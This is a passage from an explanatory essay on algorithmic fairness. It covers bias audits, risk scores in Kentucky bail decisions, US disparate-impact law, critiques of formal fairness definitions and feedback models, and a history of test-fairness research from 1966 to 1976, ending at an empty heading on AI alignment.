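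American employment law may have encouraged this. An employer generally has to show that a test is related to the job only after someone shows that it disadvantages a protected group. A clean bias audit therefore removes one of the main legal reasons to ask whether the tool works. A tool that doesn't work still harms applicants, mostly people seeking low-paid work in shops and call centres, where employers use these tools most. Comparing one tool's results by race and sex can't detect that pattern.

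### Judges in Kentucky

The law professor Megan Stevenson studied what happened when Kentucky's judges began using a risk score to set bail. Narayanan quotes her finding that white defendants gained more than Black defendants, although the score was no more biased than the judges had been. The gap arose because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Within each county, releases rose by similar amounts for both races.

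An invented example shows how this can happen. A rural county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and its release rate rises by 15 points for both groups. A city has 500 of each, and its rate rises by five points for both. Across the two places, the white release rate rises by 11.4 points and the Black rate by 6.7. This gap comes from how much the judges in each place changed their decisions, so a state that wanted to close it would have to look at its judges. Changing the score's error rates would not directly address it.

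This is better evidence than the experiments with online workers, since the judges were deciding real cases. It also shows why simulations can mislead. Narayanan cites a simulation in which an algorithm reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime, but a court gets that result only if its judges follow the algorithm. They often have moral reasons not to, such as thinking that a young defendant is less to blame. In another study he cites, 10% of judges outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they had information that it lacked.

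### What practitioners needed

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Kenneth Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 people who worked on machine learning products and surveyed 267. Researchers mostly offered algorithms that corrected a model trained on a fixed dataset, but product teams often had some control over their data and wanted help deciding what to collect. Many teams also did not know their users' race or sex, which most fairness metrics require.

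Missing data later caused similar trouble in New York's audits and in Meta's guesses about race. Equalized odds and the other group definitions assume that someone has recorded each person's group. That assumption is harmless in a proof, but many companies that might want to use the result don't have those records.

*Auditing Work (2024)* draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners involved in New York's audits and concludes that the law failed to create an effective auditing system. The law had problems that better fairness metrics would not have solved. Auditors had trouble getting the data they needed. The law puts its duties on employers, but vendors usually hold the models and training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back (2024)* points out that the rules also don't specify whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

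### The law behind the metrics

American companies measure disparities largely because disparities can get them sued. In a disparate-impact claim, a plaintiff challenges a practice that harms one group more than another without a good enough justification, even if nobody intended the harm. Congress wrote such claims into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognized them in housing in 2015.

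The law also restricts how a company may correct a disparity. The 1991 statute forbids employers from using different cutoffs on employment tests for different races or sexes. Post-processing with a separate threshold for each group did best in Cruz and Hardt's comparison, but an American employer that used it on a hiring test would probably break the law.

Keswani and Celis, in *Algorithmic Fairness From the Perspective of Legal Anti-discrimination Principles*, connect the field's weak results to an older legal debate. The anti-classification principle says that decisions should not depend on a person's race or sex. The anti-subordination principle says that policy should dismantle the hierarchies that keep some groups down, even if it has to take race into account. Keswani and Celis argue that popular fairness methods follow anti-classification and share its failures. In one example, California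 replaced race-based preferences in university admissions with guaranteed places for top students from every district, and under-represented minority students then earned fewer degrees and lower wages. Equalized odds fits their classification imperfectly, because satisfying it can involve setting a separate threshold for each group, which openly uses group membership. But they are right that a lender can satisfy most of these fairness definitions without addressing why one group has less money.

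Federal support for disparate-impact claims has since weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to deprioritize enforcement based on disparate impact. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, decided to close its pending disparate-impact cases. In December the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact in programs that receive federal money. Workers can still sue, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute, but they must do so without the commission's investigators. Court oversight of Meta's settlement was due to end in June 2026, which may leave Meta free to weaken its system.

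Some states have moved the other way. Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that since January 2026 Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for race or another protected characteristic. As of June, the state had postponed its detailed rules on notifying employees. From October 2027, Connecticut will require notices but not bias audits, although its courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. That gives employers some reason to keep testing, but neither law, as Cunningham and Witt describe it, specifies which fairness metric to use.

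### How much theory had to do with it

Narayanan says that none of the successes he lists would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action or the threat of it. Imana and colleagues credit the change at Meta to journalism, civil rights audits and academic research. The research they cite is mostly experiments in which people bought ads and recorded who saw them, and these required no theorems. Meta's variance formula is the total variation distance that Dwork and colleagues used in 2011, but statisticians had used it long before, so the match is only weak evidence that their paper influenced Meta. New York's impact ratio comes from federal guidelines that are older than the field of algorithmic fairness.

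Theorists may have helped indirectly, by making disparities in software a respectable subject for computer scientists and by training some of the people who later ran the audits. How much this mattered is unclear, because ProPublica's reporting and the lawsuits would have drawn attention to these disparities anyway.

Multicalibration is the clearest case of a theorists' definition reaching a large company. Meta uses it through its MCGrad algorithm, but had a commercial reason to adopt it because it improved predictions. By contrast, Meta built its Variance Reduction System, which made ads more expensive, only after the government took legal action.

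## The critique of formalism and the five abstraction traps

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argued that researchers were wrong to look for fairness in algorithms at all. Computer science students learn early to treat a system as a black box, described by its inputs, its outputs and the relationship between them, and fairness researchers had treated fairness as one more property of the box. Selbst and colleagues argued that fairness and justice belong to social and legal systems, such as criminal justice and employment, and that an algorithm is only a tool inside such a system. Calling the algorithm fair by itself is therefore a category error.

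The critics knew the field from working in it. Two of the five, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, had co-written the 2016 paper on the beliefs behind different definitions of fairness. The critics thought most papers in the field were excellent on their own terms, but objected to the method those papers shared.

One can accept the general argument and still think that a biased score makes a court less fair. The more useful part of the critique is its list of five "traps", errors that come from leaving the social setting out of the model. For each trap, one can ask whether theorists could add what they left out to their models.

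### The judge outside the frame

The framing trap is a failure to model the whole system over which someone wants to enforce fairness. A risk tool produces a rating, but what matters to a defendant is whether the judge sends him home or to jail. A vendor might promise that if a court detains everyone rated high risk, the detention rates of two racial groups will be equal. Suppose the tool rates defendants like this:

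| Rating | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High | 20% | 20% |
| Medium | 40% | 20% |
| Low | 40% | 60% |

A judge who follows the tool exactly detains 20% of each group. Another judge thinks the tool is too lenient, so she also detains half of the defendants with a medium rating. As a result, she detains 40% of group A and 30% of group B. She has treated people with the same rating alike, whatever their race, but the two groups' detention rates, which were supposed to be equal, differ by 10 percentage points.

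The gap can be much larger if the judge's departures from the tool depend on race. Suppose the tool's recommended detention rates for the groups differ by at most X, and the judge departs from the recommendations in a share *q* of each group's cases. Each group's detention rate can then be up to *q* above or below its recommended rate, so the best guarantee is that the groups' detention rates differ by at most X + 2*q*. If X is 2 points and the judge departs in 10% of cases, the limit rises to 22 points.

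Real judges depart from scores, as the Kentucky study showed. Selbst and colleagues recommend "heterogeneous engineering", the sociologist John Law's term for designing the human and technical parts of a system together. Researchers would include at least one social element in the model as well as the software. Theorists can do this without a new concept of fairness. The bound of X + 2*q* already includes the judge, and a court could estimate *q* from its records. But the bound is weak, and a stronger one would require data on how particular judges respond to scores.

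### Tools that move between settings

The portability trap is a failure to see that a tool designed for one social setting may mislead or harm people in another. Programmers value reusable code, and predicting rearrest, loan default and poor job performance are all the same problem for a learning algorithm, so programmers may be tempted to use the same fairness method for each.

In court, a false positive can keep a harmless person in jail. In résumé screening, a false positive gives a weak applicant an interview and takes up the interviewer's time, while a false negative ends a good applicant's chances. Software that equalizes false positive rates would therefore address a serious harm in court, but in résumé screening it would equalize only how often weak applicants get interviews.

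Selbst and colleagues compare this to electrical equipment that French engineers designed for West Africa. The equipment failed because the engineers had not considered how villages would share generators or pay for electricity. Selbst and colleagues add that even two courts may have different concerns about fairness, so tailoring a tool to one court makes it less suitable for the other.

This charge is stronger against software than against theorems. Chouldechova's identity holds in both courts and hospitals, and its premises are explicit. A toolkit labeled "fair" also has premises, but its users may never see them. Selbst and colleagues ask researchers to state the intended uses and limits of their code, which would take theorists little effort. Companies would have more work, because they would have to check whether a ready-made method suits their own setting.

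### What a formula leaves out of fairness

Selbst and colleagues define the formalism trap as a failure to account for the full meaning of concepts such as fairness, which mathematics cannot settle. They argue that mathematics gives no way to choose between conflicting definitions of fairness. The theorists who proved the incompatibility theorems had already accepted this. Selbst and colleagues also make the stronger claim that there may be no valid mathematical definition, because fairness is procedural, contextual and contestable.

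American employment law shows what "procedural" means here. An employer who fires a worker because of her race breaks the law, even though firing her for a lawful reason would have the same outcome. Computer scientists had turned the 80% (or four-fifths) rule into a formula and named it "disparate impact". But in a legal case, a ratio below 80% is only the first step. The employer can then defend its test by showing that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that discriminates less.

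Suppose a fire department and a bank hiring clerks give applicants the same strength test, which 80% of men and 40% of women pass. The ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 50% in both cases. The fire department may be able to show that its staff need the strength, but the bank cannot. No formula that uses only selection rates can distinguish between the two cases. The fire department would also lose a discrimination case if it had turned down a hose-carrying drill that predicts performance equally well and that more women pass.

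Fairness depends on context because people draw distinctions all the time and only some of them are wrong. Selbst and colleagues cite the philosopher Deborah Hellman, who argues that only the cultural context can show which ones are wrong. An employer who avoids hiring left-handed people is odd, but one who avoids hiring Black people continues a long history of subordination. The law also treats distinctions differently depending on the characteristic, the area of life and the kind of organization involved.

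Fairness is contestable because legislatures, courts and political movements keep changing what it requires. A company that writes one version into software is settling a disputed question, usually without consulting anyone. Selbst and colleagues also worry about "rhetorical closure", where people stop arguing about a problem because they have redefined it as one they can solve. A vendor might consider its tool fair simply because the tool contains a mathematical model of fairness.

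*Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) gave the best reply to this charge. Two of its coauthors, Kleinberg and Raghavan, had proved the incompatibility theorem for risk scores with Mullainathan. The paper argued that vague standards also conceal choices. A social worker who must act in "the best interests of the child" has wide discretion, and outsiders may find it hard to see how she uses it. A programmer has to specify what the system will predict and maximize, which gives people something definite to dispute.

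Many pretrial tools predict whether a defendant will miss a court date. Bail law addresses narrower dangers, mainly that the defendant will flee or hurt someone. But people also miss court dates because they lack transport or confuse the time. Once a tool's target is written down, a defence lawyer can point out that the tool predicts the wrong thing.

Formalization can also reveal that a goal everyone supports is ambiguous. Suppose two households are at risk of financial ruin and a city can subsidize only one. The subsidy would reduce the first household's risk from 90% to 80%, or the second's from 40% to 10%. The city should help the second if it wants to minimize the expected number of ruined households, but the first if it wants to minimize the risk of the worst-off household. Both goals are reasonable, yet Abebe and colleagues report that in some cases they rank households in exactly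 opposite order.

They also acknowledge that officials may choose a definition in private, or whichever one suits the data they already have. A measure can also become a target, as when practitioners strictly enforce the 80% rule and sometimes overlook other forms of discrimination. The benefit therefore depends on someone publishing the definition and on outsiders being able to change it.

The reply is strong against the complaint that formulas hide value choices, but weaker against the claim that fairness is procedural. Mathematics can help with part of the legal procedure, since searching for an equally accurate test with a smaller disparity is an optimization problem, but deciding whether clerks need to lift heavy weights is not. The reply also doesn't answer the contestability objection, because theorists can revise a definition whenever social views change, but they have no theorem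 about who should have the authority to revise it.

### When people respond to the tool

The ripple effect trap is a failure to understand how a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the system it enters. A judge may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because a private company is intruding on her work. COMPAS drew partly on a questionnaire, and Selbst and colleagues suspect that defendants would not answer honestly when asked how many of their friends had been arrested. A score may also change a court's aims. Preventing further crime by locking people up is only one of at least seven traditional reasons for punishment, and a court that sees a number for dangerousness may give less weight to others, such as rehabilitation.

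Theorists responded to this kind of problem by enlarging their models. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, had already asked what fairness conditions do to borrowers after they receive their loans. A borrower who repays gets a better credit score, and one who defaults gets a worse one. If π(x) is the share of a group with score x, τ(x) is the chance that the bank lends to them and Δ(x) is the expected change in their score after a loan, then the group's average score changes by

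Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x).

In an invented example, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so a loan raises the score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. The bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it profits on average only if the chance is above 80%. Group A has 100 applicants: 10 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 75% chance and 70 have a 50% chance. Group B has 900 applicants: 540 have a 90% chance and 360 have a 50% chance.

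| Policy | Loans to A | Change in A's average score | Bank's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 10 | +5.3 | 275 |
| Equal lending rates | 60 | −2.3 | 225 |
| Equal opportunity | 68 | −5.3 | 213 |
| Best for A's scores | 30 | +9.0 | 270 |

Without a fairness condition, the bank lends to 10% of A and 60% of B. If it must lend to the same share of each group, it chooses 60%, because B is much larger. It then lends to 30 members of A who have only an even chance of repaying, and their defaults lower the group's average. Requiring equal opportunity instead harms A even more in this example.

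Liu and colleagues proved that either condition can raise a group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the groups. Either one can do harm where the other helps. Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Maximizing profit never lowers the average in their model, but only because they assume any loan the bank finds profitable also raises the borrower's score on average. They also found that fairness conditions help more often when a bank underestimates a group's ability to repay.

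They proposed instead improving the disadvantaged group's scores directly, subject to a limit on the bank's lost profit. In the example, a bank that accepted a 2% loss would lend to 30 members of A and raise their average score by 9 points. To do that, the bank has to know Δ, which comes from studying borrowers rather than from a theorem. The model also covers only one round of lending and assumes that a refusal leaves an applicant's score unchanged on average. Other theorists built similar models of different settings. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) describes one of students moving from college admission to hiring, and another of customers who leave if a system serves their group badly.

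*Performative Prediction* (2020) treated the problem more generally by letting the data depend on the model that an institution deploys. Suppose a county predicts what share of defendants will miss their hearings, and sends more reminders when the prediction is higher. Without reminders, 40% would miss them, and each percentage point of predicted absence reduces the actual share by half a point. The county first predicts 40%, and 20% miss their hearings. It then lowers its prediction to 20% and sends fewer reminders, so 30% miss them. Its next predictions are 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and they eventually settle near 26.7%, where the prediction matches the outcome. If each predicted point reduced the actual share by a full point, the predictions would alternate between 40% and 0% and never settle.

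The 2020 paper proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the measure of error is well behaved and the data react weakly enough. Later theorists relaxed the second condition. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a recent result that, for a broad family of learning algorithms, a random choice among the models an algorithm has deployed is nearly stable in the long run, however the data respond.

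But a stable prediction can still be a bad one. The county's defendants did best when it wrongly predicted that 40% would miss their hearings, because with the extra reminders, only 20% did. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) used outcome indistinguishability to prove that an institution can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, however people react, but he also showed that such predictions are often undesirable.

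These models answer much of the ripple effect criticism, since they show that theorists can study feedback and discover unintended harms. They also confirm the critics' suspicion that a fairness condition can hurt the people meant to benefit from it. They are less useful for studying changes that do not appear as a shift in the data, such as a change in how a judge sees her role. Selbst and colleagues give the example of a county that adopts a tool to release more people and then, after an election, uses it to keep them in jail.

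### Whether to build the tool

A researcher falls into the solutionism trap by failing to recognize that the best solution may not involve technology. A county that wants fewer people in jail before trial could commission a risk score, or it could release everyone charged with a non-violent crime by default and might not need a score. Someone who starts with the score and only tries to improve it never compares these options. Selbst and colleagues therefore suggest checking for the traps in roughly the reverse order, beginning with whether to build anything. They are most doubtful about building where people still disagree about what is fair, or where the setting is too complex to model.

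Theorists can sometimes show why a system should not be built. Abebe and colleagues call this role "rebuttal", and they count the incompatibility theorems as an example because these apply to every possible risk score. They also describe a group of computing scholars who told US immigration authorities that no algorithm could reliably predict whether a visa applicant would become a "positively contributing member of society". The authorities later dropped their plan for such an algorithm.

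Abebe and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this kind of rebuttal. If critics object that a tool is inaccurate, its maker can improve it. But people who want to stop the police from using facial recognition gain nothing from making it equally accurate for every race. A proof that a tool cannot work is a good reason not to build it, but people who object to a tool that does work need a different argument.

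### Measuring distance from a perfect world

Political philosophers who do ideal theory describe a just world and judge the real one by how far it falls short. Those who do non-ideal theory start from an actual complaint and look for its causes and for who should act. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, argued that fairness research is ideal theory on a small scale. Researchers imagine a world in which some rate is equal across groups, measure how far the real rates are from equality, and adjust an algorithm to close the gap.

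One problem with this approach is that it compares groups only with each other. A judge who denies parole to everyone treats all groups equally but wrongs every prisoner with a good case. Individual fairness also permits rejecting everyone, and an institution minimizing its own losses would avoid this only if it loses something by keeping a prisoner in jail. A theorist could add a minimum standard of treatment to the definition, so this objection seems answerable.

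Ideal theory also ignores causes. White students are under-represented in American higher education relative to Asian students, and Black students are under-represented relative to white students. Both gaps violate statistical parity, but only the second results from a history of discrimination against the under-represented group. Fazelpour and Lipton argue that a university cannot decide what to do about either gap by using a metric that treats them alike. Hardt and colleagues had proved something similar with their two scenarios that no oblivious test can distinguish.

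Closing a gap without knowing its cause can make matters worse. Lipton and two colleagues used data on graduate admissions in computer science to test algorithms that had to equalize admission rates for men and women without seeing anyone's gender. The algorithms favoured applicants to fields that women already chose more often, such as human-computer interaction, and disadvantaged women who applied in machine learning, where there were fewer women. The university would have met its target while discouraging women from entering the fields with the fewest women.

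Fazelpour and Lipton read the incompatibility theorems in the same way. A court controls its predictions but not the history that produced different base rates, so changing its predictions cannot remove every disparity. They also worry that companies use fairness metrics as certificates. The hiring company Pymetrics, for example, called its system "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" after using just one metric.

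Fazelpour and Lipton's criticism of metrics as a guide to action is largely right, but they offer little to replace metrics. They want decision-makers to study what caused an injustice and who is responsible for fixing it, and they expect this to need human judgement for the foreseeable future. But an employer that learns its applicants had unequal schooling still has to decide whom to hire. They also accept that metrics are useful for finding disparities that deserve investigation, so they object mainly to treating the measurement as the remedy.

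### From formal to substantive fairness

Ben Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022) went further by proposing an alternative, based on a distinction in legal and political theory between formal and substantive equality. Formal equality means judging everyone by the same standard at the moment of decision. Substantive equality means dismantling the social hierarchies that put people in different positions before the decision and punish them afterwards.

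Green's best argument concerns a risk score that never errs, to which the incompatibility theorems do not apply. Black defendants in ProPublica's data reoffended more often than white defendants, so a court that detained everyone such a score flagged would detain a larger share of Black defendants. Green thinks this would punish Black communities for conditions that discrimination helped to create, while appearing fair. Someone who believes courts should detain people according to their risk, whatever its origin, can reject this conclusion. But they have to defend that belief directly, because the score's accuracy does not establish it.

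Green proposes two kinds of reform. The "relational response" reduces differences between groups before people reach court, for example through better education, welfare and housing. If base rates became equal, the conflict between the definitions would disappear. The "structural response" makes an unfavourable decision less harmful. At Broward County's false positive rates, jailing flagged defendants for a week instead of a year would cut the racial gap in average jail time, among people who would not reoffend, from two and a half months to about a day and a half.

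Green's two reforms would change the conditions that make the conflict arise or make it matter, but neither refutes the theorems. This gives a legislature a way forward, but it is less useful to a judge, who has to decide the case at hand and cannot build housing. Green also argues that formal methods are enough when a decision neither reflects nor worsens a social hierarchy, though he expects this to be uncommon in high-stakes decisions.

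The evidence for the structural response is encouraging but limited. Green cites several places that stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending, though other things may have changed at the same time. He also cites research that found detention prevents some crime in the short term but makes defendants more likely to offend later, with no net effect on crime.

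Green still sees work for computer scientists, such as directing support to people at high risk or documenting how police use stop-and-frisk. Several states already use algorithms to clear old criminal records faster. That software has to identify the right people, but using it doesn't require choosing between calibration and equal error rates.

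## An earlier case: fairness in educational and employment testing, 1966 to 1976

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited racial discrimination by larger employers and by universities that took federal money, and tests immediately came under suspicion. That year an Illinois examiner found that Motorola had discriminated against Leon Myart, a Black applicant, because its five-minute screening test took no account of the disadvantages some groups had faced. The state's supreme court found that Myart had actually passed the test and declined to rule on whether it was fair. Testing researchers spent the next decade trying to define a fair test.

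Hutchinson and Mitchell found most of the modern definitions of fairness in work on testing from 1966 to 1976. If psychologists also wrote conflicting definitions and then failed to choose among them, the habits of computer scientists are probably not the main reason the same thing happened in algorithmic fairness.

### From biased tests to fair selection

In 1966 T. Anne Cleary, of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), asked whether a college could use one formula to predict every student's grades from a test score. She called a test biased for a group if the formula consistently predicted that group's grades too high or too low. Suppose the formula predicts an average grade of 2.5 for everyone with a certain score, but Black students with that score average 2.8. A college that relies on the formula will turn away Black applicants it should have admitted.

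Cleary compared SAT scores with grades at three state-supported colleges. She identified Black students from an admissions office's records, a list from the NAACP and class photographs. She found little evidence of bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted better grades for Black students than they got, though Hutchinson and Mitchell note that the grades may have been more biased than the test.

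Robert Guion, who studied employment, wrote in the same year that discrimination is unfair when people with equal chances of success on the job have unequal chances of being hired. This is individual fairness with similarity measured by the chance of success, which nobody can observe. The Association of Black Psychologists, formed in 1969, wanted a moratorium on standardized tests rather than a better definition of bias.

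Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that earlier discussions had assumed that the record of success was perfectly relevant and unbiased. He also thought researchers should judge how an institution uses the scores, not only the test itself. (Selbst and colleagues made a broader version of this point about algorithms in 2019.) He proposed that a college select from each group in proportion to the share that would succeed. If 50% of one group and 80% of another would succeed, the selection rates should be in the ratio 50 to 80.

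Nancy Cole, in *Bias in Selection*, proposed that applicants who would succeed should have the same chance of selection whatever their group. Hardt and colleagues later gave this condition nearly the same name, equal opportunity. Cole compared the rules using a hypothetical college with 100 places, 100 minority applicants and 400 majority applicants. About 31% of the minority applicants and 50% of the majority applicants would succeed. The same formula predicts success equally well for both groups, so Cleary would have found no bias.

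| Rule | Minority applicants selected | Majority applicants selected | Expected successes among the 100 selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted performance (Cleary) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 76 |
| Thorndike | 13.3% | 21.6% | 76 |
| Cole | 16.4% | 20.9% | 75 |

If the college takes the applicants with the highest predictions, a minority applicant who would succeed has about a 10% chance of a place, compared with about 37% for a majority applicant who would succeed. Cole's rule gives both a 32% chance, but about one fewer of every hundred applicants selected would succeed. The drop was larger in some of her other cases, and in one of them the share of selected applicants who would succeed fell from 88% to 81%.

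Cole's main argument was that when a test predicts badly for a group, the institution using it should bear the burden by admitting more of that group. Few members of such a group get high predictions, so a college that selects on predictions alone admits few of them. In another of her cases, such a college would admit no minority applicants, although 16% of them could succeed. Hardt and colleagues defended equalized odds with much the same argument in 2016.

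Robert Linn added another definition in 1973, without recommending it. It required that the people selected from each group be equally likely to succeed, which is the standard Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. Flaugher (1973), in *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection*, presented four models of fair selection: Cleary's, Cole's, Thorndike's and Richard Darlington's.

### Darlington's four correlations

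Darlington had shown in 1971 why researchers could not adopt all the definitions at once, by writing each one as a condition on the correlation between a person's group and test score.

Suppose the correlation between group and outcome is 0.2, as in Darlington's graph, and the correlation between score and outcome, called the test's validity, is 0.5. If the two groups are equally large, a correlation of 0.2 means that their average outcomes differ by 0.4 standard deviations, so each condition also fixes the gap between their average scores.

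| Criterion | Required correlation between group and score | Value here | Gap in average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cleary | group–outcome correlation ÷ validity | 0.4 | 0.8 standard deviations |
| 2. Thorndike | group–outcome correlation | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3. Equal scores for equal outcomes | group–outcome correlation × validity | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4. No difference in scores | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the first criterion, the gap in scores has to predict the gap in outcomes correctly. With a validity of 0.5, each standard deviation of score predicts half a standard deviation of outcome, so a gap of 0.4 in outcomes requires a gap of 0.8 in scores. The third criterion requires people with the same outcome to have the same average score in both groups. Each standard deviation of outcome predicts half a standard deviation of score, so the same gap of 0.4 in outcomes requires a gap of 0.2 in scores.

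The criteria differ more when the test predicts less well. At a validity of 0.25, the first criterion requires a correlation of 0.8 between group and score, while the third requires 0.05. Below a validity of 0.2, no test can satisfy the first criterion, because the required correlation would exceed 1. The first three criteria agree only if the test predicts perfectly or the groups have the same average outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues found the same two exceptions for risk scores in 2016.

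Hutchinson and Mitchell believe that the first formula also needs an assumption Darlington did not mention, that group, score and outcome have a multivariate normal distribution. A label with only two values, such as Black or white, cannot be normally distributed. Darlington's conditions are therefore looser than the modern definitions they resemble. For example, a test might underpredict outcomes for a group's strongest members and overpredict them for its weakest, and the two errors could cancel out in the correlation.

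Thorndike's value of 0.2 is the geometric mean of 0.4 and 0.1, so his criterion is in a sense a compromise. Darlington warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody". He preferred that the institution state how much it valued selecting members of a disadvantaged group. It would choose a number *k*, add *k* points to each minority applicant's predicted performance, and select the applicants with the highest resulting predictions. In Cole's example, *k* = 0.5 leads the college to select 20% of each group. The institution cannot derive *k* from statistics, but its critics can at least see the value it chose.

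### Why the search for definitions stopped

In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to fairness. Its lead article, by Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick, considered requiring equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates across groups, a criterion now called equalized odds. They rejected it partly because they mistakenly thought it required the groups to have equal base rates. But a college can accept 60% of those who would succeed and reject 80% of those who would fail in each group, whatever the groups' base rates.

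Their objection to Thorndike was better. In Cole's example, Thorndike's rule selects 0.43 applicants from each group for every one who would succeed. But it rejects 1.25 minority applicants for every one who would fail, compared with 1.57 for the majority. Petersen and Novick showed that both ratios can match across groups only if the groups have equal base rates or the college selects exactly as many people from each group as would succeed. Cole's college cannot select that many, because it has 100 places and about 231 applicants who would succeed.

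They concluded that the existing models could justify the discrimination they were meant to correct, and proposed maximizing expected utility instead. Suppose a college values each graduate at 1 and each dropout at −1. It should admit anyone with more than a 50% chance of graduating. If it values a disadvantaged graduate at 1.5, it should admit disadvantaged applicants whose chance is above 40%. Someone still has to defend the choice of 1.5, because the theory only converts values into cutoffs.

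Linn reached a similar conclusion in 1976, writing that "Values are implicit in the models" and that researchers had to deal with them explicitly. John Hunter and Frank Schmidt also traced the definitions of fairness to rival ethical views, such as individualism and proportional representation. By then the field had many definitions but no agreed way to choose among them.

According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, research on quantitative definitions of test fairness seems to have halted immediately after the 1976 issue. They explain that it was unclear when to prefer one competing definition over another, and that the work lost touch with the practical needs of politics and the law. These causes are plausible but hard to separate from the politics of the period, when opponents attacked group-based measures as reverse discrimination. Broader research on test bias continued. Flaugher (1977) reviewed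 it in *The Many Definitions of Test Bias* and found a widespread failure to interpret scores properly.

In 1981 the US Employment Service began using one group-based method, without public debate. It ranked each test-taker only against members of the same ethnic group. A Black applicant who did better than 70% of Black test-takers got the same rank as a white applicant who did better than 70% of white test-takers, so every group had the same share of people above any cutoff, which amounts to statistical parity. Congress banned the practice, known as race-norming, in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which also forbids separate cutoffs for different groups.

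In 2001 Cole and Michael Zieky called the results of the research "ultimately disappointing". It had produced no generally accepted way to decide whether a test was fair. They added that the public worried most about the misuse of test results, and that their profession had generally failed to act strongly against such misuse.

### What survived

Testing researchers had more lasting success with individual questions. A question shows differential item functioning if people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Cleary and Thomas Hilton looked for bias in questions as early as 1968, and Janice Scheuneman published a similar definition in 1979.

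In practice, test designers usually use the test's own total score as the measure of ability. Suppose that among people who scored 30 out of 40, 80% of one group and 55% of another answered question 12 correctly. The designers would examine the question, perhaps find that it used golf vocabulary to test arithmetic, and rewrite or remove it.

This approach doesn't need an outside record of success. *Detecting and Correcting Test Item Bias with a Logistic Response Model* argues that any method relying on such a record must assume it is unbiased, and that the difficulty of constructing one is a reason to study people's answers instead. But the method can't detect a bias shared by every question. If they all understate a group's ability equally, the total score does too, and no single question stands out. The method also doesn't determine which applicants a college should admit.

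Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008) proved in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* that two kinds of fairness in testing generally conflict. A test that treats people of equal ability identically will usually produce different error rates for different groups. If one group has higher average ability, its qualified members tend to be further above the required level, so an imperfect test misses a smaller share of them. The result came eight years before the theorems about risk scores, and Heesen and Romeijn later returned to it.

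Professional bodies have since made fairness part of the definition of a good test, without reducing it to a formula. In 2014, the American educational and psychological associations that publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* combined three chapters into one on fairness, which the Buros Center for Testing's *2014 Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* describes as the most extensive change to any chapter. The *Standards*, as quoted by ETS, call fairness "a fundamental validity issue", meaning that it affects whether a score supports the conclusions people draw from it. The Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing* gives the example of a mathematics test whose language is a barrier for some students, and notes that the 2014 edition gave test developers more responsibility for fairness. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee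 for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced a committee to revise the *Standards* again.

### How well the two cases match

Hutchinson and Mitchell say that insights from testing had "largely gone overlooked" in later work. When they presented their history at the algorithmic fairness field's conference in January 2019, computer scientists had already published their main fairness definitions and incompatibility theorems. The claim is an informed judgement rather than a count of citations, but it suggests that computer scientists mostly worked without drawing on the earlier research on testing.

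It is not very surprising that the same definitions recurred. A table that sorts people by whether they were selected and whether they would succeed has only four cells, so anyone who compares two groups will soon try the same few ratios. The conflict between those ratios is a mathematical fact. The similarity in how researchers responded is more informative. In both fields, they produced definitions faster than anyone could choose among them, then concluded that the choice depended on values. The mathematics did not force this response, although the two fields also shared a country and a body of civil rights law, which may help explain it.

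Computer scientists did have better tools. Testing researchers could already satisfy many of their definitions, but Cole found her cutoffs by trial and error in printed tables, assuming normal distributions, two groups and one predictor. Multicalibration covers thousands of overlapping subgroups without assuming any particular distribution. Theorists also proved claims that psychologists had only asserted. Anne Anastasi wrote in 1961 that no test score can reveal the origin of the behaviour it reflects, and in 2016 Hardt and colleagues proved a version of this with their two indistinguishable scenarios.

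The computer scientists' tools also had other uses. Multicalibration turned out to be useful in complexity theory and at Meta, whereas a psychologist who lost hope of defining fair selection had little reason to keep refining Thorndike's ratio. This probably helps explain why computer scientists were still publishing on fairness 15 years after their first definition, while the testing researchers had stopped after ten. Testing, however, had the advantage of a professional code that makes test developers responsible for fairness and a routine check for biased questions. As of 2018, Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no equivalent check for the features in a machine learning model.

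## What theorists have defined and proved about AI alignment

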